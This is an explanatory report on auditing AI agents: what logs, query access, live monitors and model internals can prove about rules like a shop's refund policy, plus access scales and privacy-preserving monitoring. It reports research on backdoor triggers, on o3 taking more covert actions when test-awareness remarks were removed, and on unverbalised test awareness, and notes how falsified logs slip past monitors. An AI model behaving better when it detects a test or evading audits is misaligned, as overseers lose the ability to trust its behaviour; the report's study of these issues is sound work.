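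The amended AI Act has a different payment model for some high-risk systems. A developer that needs a notified body under the ordinary procedure in Annex VII can usually choose which one. For high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment, the developer still pays, but the Commission chooses the notified body and can withdraw the assignment if the body performs badly. This seems a real improvement, though it will affect few systems, since most of those in Annex III need no outside assessment.

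An independent audit can still be useless if the law requires too little. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer can meet the audit requirement even if the result it publishes is bad. Self-assessment tools have a similar weakness. Tao and colleagues found that the questionnaires for the AI Act did not validate what users entered, and that the resulting reports often repeated the legal duties without specifying who should do what next.

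Temporal logic doesn't protect against this by itself. Suppose a law required a yearly audit of the shop's refund rule. The shop could give the auditor a formula, a log and a monitor that reports no violations, and all three could be genuine. But the formula might let the first approval of the day cover every later refund, or the labelling function might count a request for approval as an approval. The log might also leave out store credit.

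Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own criteria instead of just confirming results on criteria the company chose. The shop's auditor would therefore write or at least revise the formula, test the labelling function on cases the shop has not seen, and compare a sample of refunds with the bank's records. The formula has a practical advantage over a general verdict of "compliant" because a second auditor with the same log can repeat the check and should get the same answer.

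They also argue that an audit's findings should state the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse when those conditions change. The audit result might hold only while the shop keeps the same payment tools and definition of approval. If the shop gave the agent a new tool for issuing vouchers in March, a January audit would no longer cover everything the agent can pay out.

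## What can an auditor establish with each kind of access?

The shop might give an auditor a copy of last quarter's log, permission to test the agent, a live feed of its tool calls, or its code and weights. The auditor can use the same formulas in each case, but the kind of access determines which runs the verdicts cover and how much they depend on the shop's honesty.

### An existing log

An auditor can prove a violation from a log. If the log contains a refund for an order and no earlier approval, the agent broke the refund rule, provided that the log is genuine and complete and the labels are right.

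A log without violations shows that the agent complied in the recorded sessions, but not that it will comply in others. For example, the supervisor may have approved every refund within a minute, so the agent never had to wait long. As with test runs, the auditor can use the number of clean sessions to put an upper bound on the violation rate, but the bound applies only to independent sessions like those in the log.

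With a log that includes the shop's accounts, an auditor can check the invoice rule for every invoice older than the deadline. If the rule has no deadline, the auditor can't decide whether an unpaid invoice breaks it until someone chooses where the trace ends. For the loan model, the log can show that Anna and Ben had the same score and got different decisions, but not what the model would have decided if Ben had been a woman.

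### Permission to query the system

An auditor who can query the system can create situations missing from the log. She can play a customer who presses for money while the supervisor is away, then run an ordinary monitor on the resulting trace. She can also resubmit Ben's application with only his sex changed. Alamdari and colleagues' method for predicting violations also requires query access, because it samples possible continuations from the agent's model.

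Queries can reveal violations that no customer has triggered yet, but they can't rule out all violations, because there are too many possible conversations to try. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a suitably modest conclusion, in which the auditor reports how long the evaluation lasted, what access they had, and that they found no evidence of the dangerous ability in question.

The auditor also needs access to the whole product. If she can query only the underlying language model, without the shop's instructions and tools, she can't learn whether the product issues unapproved refunds. The shop should not be able to watch her tests, because it could then prepare the agent for them.

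### A live feed of tool calls

If the auditor's own monitor receives each tool call as it happens, the shop can't edit the record afterwards. The monitor can give the same verdicts as a check of the log, but sooner. It still misses a refund that an employee issues by hand through the bank's website.

The monitor needs a record of what happened before it was switched on. Without one, it will report a false violation if the agent issues a refund that the supervisor approved before then. It would do the same if the shop had deleted the approval from a log. The shop can prevent the first error by supplying a list of open approvals, but the auditor then has to trust the list.

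The monitor could also block unapproved refunds, but an auditor who operated it would later have to judge whether her own control worked. Brundage and colleagues want auditing firms to keep their audits strictly separate from other services.

### Code, weights and internal states

With access to the code, an auditor can reach a verdict about runs that nobody has seen. Suppose every refund has to pass through a short program that checks for an approval. If the auditor can prove that the program is correct and that no other path leads to the payment system, the refund rule holds whatever the language model does. The invoice rule is harder to guarantee, because even a correct payment program can't pay an invoice if the account is empty.

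The weights are much less useful for these two rules, because nobody can currently read a language model's weights and conclude that it will always wait for approval. For the refund rule, an auditor may therefore learn more from a few dozen lines of ordinary code than from billions of weights. She still has to confirm that the shop is running the code she read and that the approvals in its database came from a supervisor.

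### Two scales from 2026

In January 2026, researchers published two scales for outside scrutiny of the most capable models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access. Evaluators can query the model, read its written reasoning and turn off its safety filters, but they can't see its internal states.
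- AL2 is grey-box access. Evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- AL3 is white-box access. Evaluators can also read and change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

Evaluators also get more information about the model at each higher level, such as full internal test reports at AL3. They should have at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues point out that, in practice, outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

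Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box queries and some documents, for weeks | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of logs and staff interviews, for months | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
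| AAL-3 | White-box access and continuous monitoring, for years | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Both scales are for companies that develop frontier models, so the costs are a poor guide to the cost of auditing a shop.

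An auditor could check temporal-logic formulas at any of the four levels. At AAL-1, she would check traces from her own queries. At AAL-2, she could add samples of the company's logs, and at AAL-3 she could monitor continuously. AAL-4 would give her strong evidence that nobody had altered the logs. The refund formula would stay the same, but she would have better reasons to believe the trace at the higher levels.

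The three access levels fit this work less well because they mainly describe access to a model. An auditor could determine whether the agent had broken the refund rule from the shop's complete log alone, but not from AL3 access to the model alone.

### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 FAccT conference paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the best-known case against relying on queries. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it. With white-box access, she can change the model's internal states directly and may bring out the behaviour without the trigger.

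Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. When they removed remarks about being tested, its rate of covert actions, a measure of deception, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

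Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough, because the model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic found signs of this unwritten awareness in the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get access to activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect such awareness. It also wants them to have the same access as a company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

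Apollo Research tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. It also says evaluators must assume that awareness of testing is always present and affects the results of every black-box evaluation. The o3 experiment shows that such awareness can change behaviour a lot, but not that it always does. Still, an evaluator who has only black-box access and sees only good behaviour can't tell whether awareness of testing affected the results.

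This problem affects the shop's tests before release. If the made-up customers all have names like "Test User 4", the agent may wait for approval with them but not with real customers. A log of real sessions largely avoids the problem, because it records what the agent did when money was at stake. But the log can't prevent the first violation, and it is little help with a disaster that has not happened yet.

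### Costs, and rules that need no internals

Deeper access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its architecture. Evaluators who can inspect the safety filters may learn how to get past them, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass on what she has learned.

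Developers can reduce these risks by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards make AL2 feasible now. Secure computing environments that protect both sides are less mature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have helped test one, but only on small systems that were not in use.

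In the shop's case, the greatest risk to personal data comes from the log, which contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. Checking the refund formula requires very little of this, so the shop could give the auditor only the type of each event, its time and a code for the order. But she could not then check the labels, for example whether an "approval" was really a message asking for one. One compromise is to give her the full text of a small random sample.

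Alamdari and colleagues' approach doesn't need weights or source code, because its rules are about what a product does. This suits companies that buy in a model, since they have no internals to show an auditor. The case for auditing without internals is convincing for rules about refunds, payments and disclosures. It doesn't extend to claims like "this model would never deceive its users", because that includes situations that may not be in any log. Much of the dispute over black-box audits comes from not distinguishing claims about what a product did from claims about what a model would do.

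### Logs with missing entries

The three-valued approach extends naturally to a log with a known gap. The auditor considers everything that could have happened in the gap, and reports a verdict only if it would be the same in every case. For the refund rule and a single order, this gives:

| What the log contains, in order | Verdict |
|---|---|
| approval, gap, refund | satisfied |
| refund, gap | violated |
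| gap, refund | undecided |
| gap, approval, refund | undecided |

In the third log, the gap may contain the approval. In the last one, it may contain an earlier refund that nobody had approved.

If the shop deletes an unapproved refund from the log without a trace, the rest of the log looks compliant, and an auditor may not know that anything is missing. A tamper-evident log lets the auditor detect such deletions, for instance by storing with each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone removes an entry, the fingerprint stored with the next one no longer matches. Someone outside the shop has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, because otherwise the shop could recompute the whole chain. Even then, the auditor still can't detect an event that the shop never recorded.

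Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to find withheld information, including random samples of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. If the shop had no good reason for withholding its approval records, the auditor could count the refunds as unapproved. The logical verdict would still be "undecided", so her report should say that the finding is based on the refusal.

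### Is it the same system?

An audit of one version may provide little evidence about the next. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change substantially in the weeks before release, so customers may get a different version from the one outsiders tested. A shop's agent can also change without a new model, for instance when someone rewrites its instructions or adds a tool.

At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models, perhaps by sending both the same prompts and comparing the answers. A large difference would show that something had changed, but a small one wouldn't rule out a change that affects only rare requests. A fingerprint of the weights can prove that two files are identical, but not that the company uses that file to answer customers. Brundage and colleagues therefore include hardware checks at AAL-4.

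Confirming the system's version matters less when an auditor checks past logs, because they come from the system that customers used. But if the shop replaced its model in the last days of June, a log from January to June that shows no violations may contain only a few sessions with the new model. The log should therefore record the version in use at each step.

### Checking a log without seeing it

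Cryptography makes it possible to check a log against a formula while keeping both secret. *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) converts a formula to an automaton and runs it on encrypted data. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) extends the method to signal temporal logic. In both papers, only the monitored system can decrypt the verdict. This would suit a patient who wants a server to check her blood sugar readings, but an auditor needs to learn the verdict herself.

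Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, give the verdict to the monitor instead. They turn the rule into a circuit of simple logical gates. At each step, the monitored system encrypts the gates and sends them to the monitor, along with keys that decrypt only the results for the actual data. The monitor learns only whether a violation has occurred. In one version both sides know the rule, and in the other only the monitor does. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) uses a similar technique with a circuit that accepts any formula up to a certain size.

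Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing The Secret*, made such monitoring much faster by dividing the monitor among several computers. For a single order, the refund rule could work like this with three computers:

1. At each step, the shop's system represents *refund* and *approval* as bits, 1 for true and 0 for false. It splits each bit into three random-looking pieces, which contain an odd number of ones if the bit is 1 and an even number if it is 0. For example, a refund could become 0, 1 and 0. Each computer receives one piece.
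2. The computers work on the pieces to calculate two new bits, which also stay in pieces. One bit records whether the agent has issued a refund with no approval so far, and the other whether there has been an approval.
3. The computers combine the pieces of the first bit only. If it is 1, they report a violation and stop. Otherwise they keep the pieces of the second bit for the next step.

With this way of splitting, even two computers together can't recover a bit. The tests used a slightly different method, which kept the data secret only if no two of the three computers pooled what they had.

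One test rule compared the numbers of two types of employee in an office building, using counts from its doors. Each step took 0.07 seconds with 10 doors and 0.18 seconds with 1,000. Henzinger and colleagues had needed about 19 seconds per step for a version with far fewer doors. The slowest test by Karimi and colleagues, which tracked 1,000 software locks, took 1.27 seconds per step. The refund rule is much simpler, so speed should not be an obstacle for a customer-service agent.

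A bigger obstacle is that both protocols assume everyone follows the instructions, even if some participants try to learn more than they should. A shop that enters a false approval or leaves out a refund will pass the check. The auditor can't look for the error in the original messages, because the protocols are designed to hide them. Someone she trusts would have to check the labels first.

Whether a rule should be secret is also debatable. Henzinger and colleagues point to an English hospital trust that neglected patients to meet financial targets, and argue that a hidden rule is harder to game. But people usually need to know a rule to follow it, and laws are public. Secrecy also puts the shop's customers at risk, because a shop that can't see the rule can't tell whether the auditor is looking for unapproved refunds or for a particular person's complaint.

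### Proving that a secret design follows a rule

A company may want to show that all possible runs comply without revealing how its system works. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to proving that a secret mathematical model satisfies a public LTL formula.

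The company first publishes a commitment, which hides the model but prevents the company from substituting another one later. It also publishes a certificate that assigns a number to each situation the model can be in. Suppose the company wants to prove that its agent eventually closes every case, and the agent closes a case after three unanswered reminders. The number could be how many steps are left before the case must close. Every step lowers the number, and it can't fall forever, so no run leaves the case open. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the numbers fit the committed model.

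The largest model tested successfully had about two million states and described how a computer requests a network address. The proof took 25 minutes to produce and three minutes to check. The method used works only for models written as simple rules about whole numbers. A slower, more general method reached its limit at about 4,000 states. Either method might work for a fixed refund workflow, but not for the language model inside it.

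Berrang and colleagues warn that the public certificate can reveal something about the system. From the shop's certificate, customers could work out how long they have to stay silent before the agent closes their case. The commitment also ties the proof to a model, not to the software that the shop runs, so an auditor would still need to confirm that the software matches the model, for example by inspecting it or monitoring its steps.
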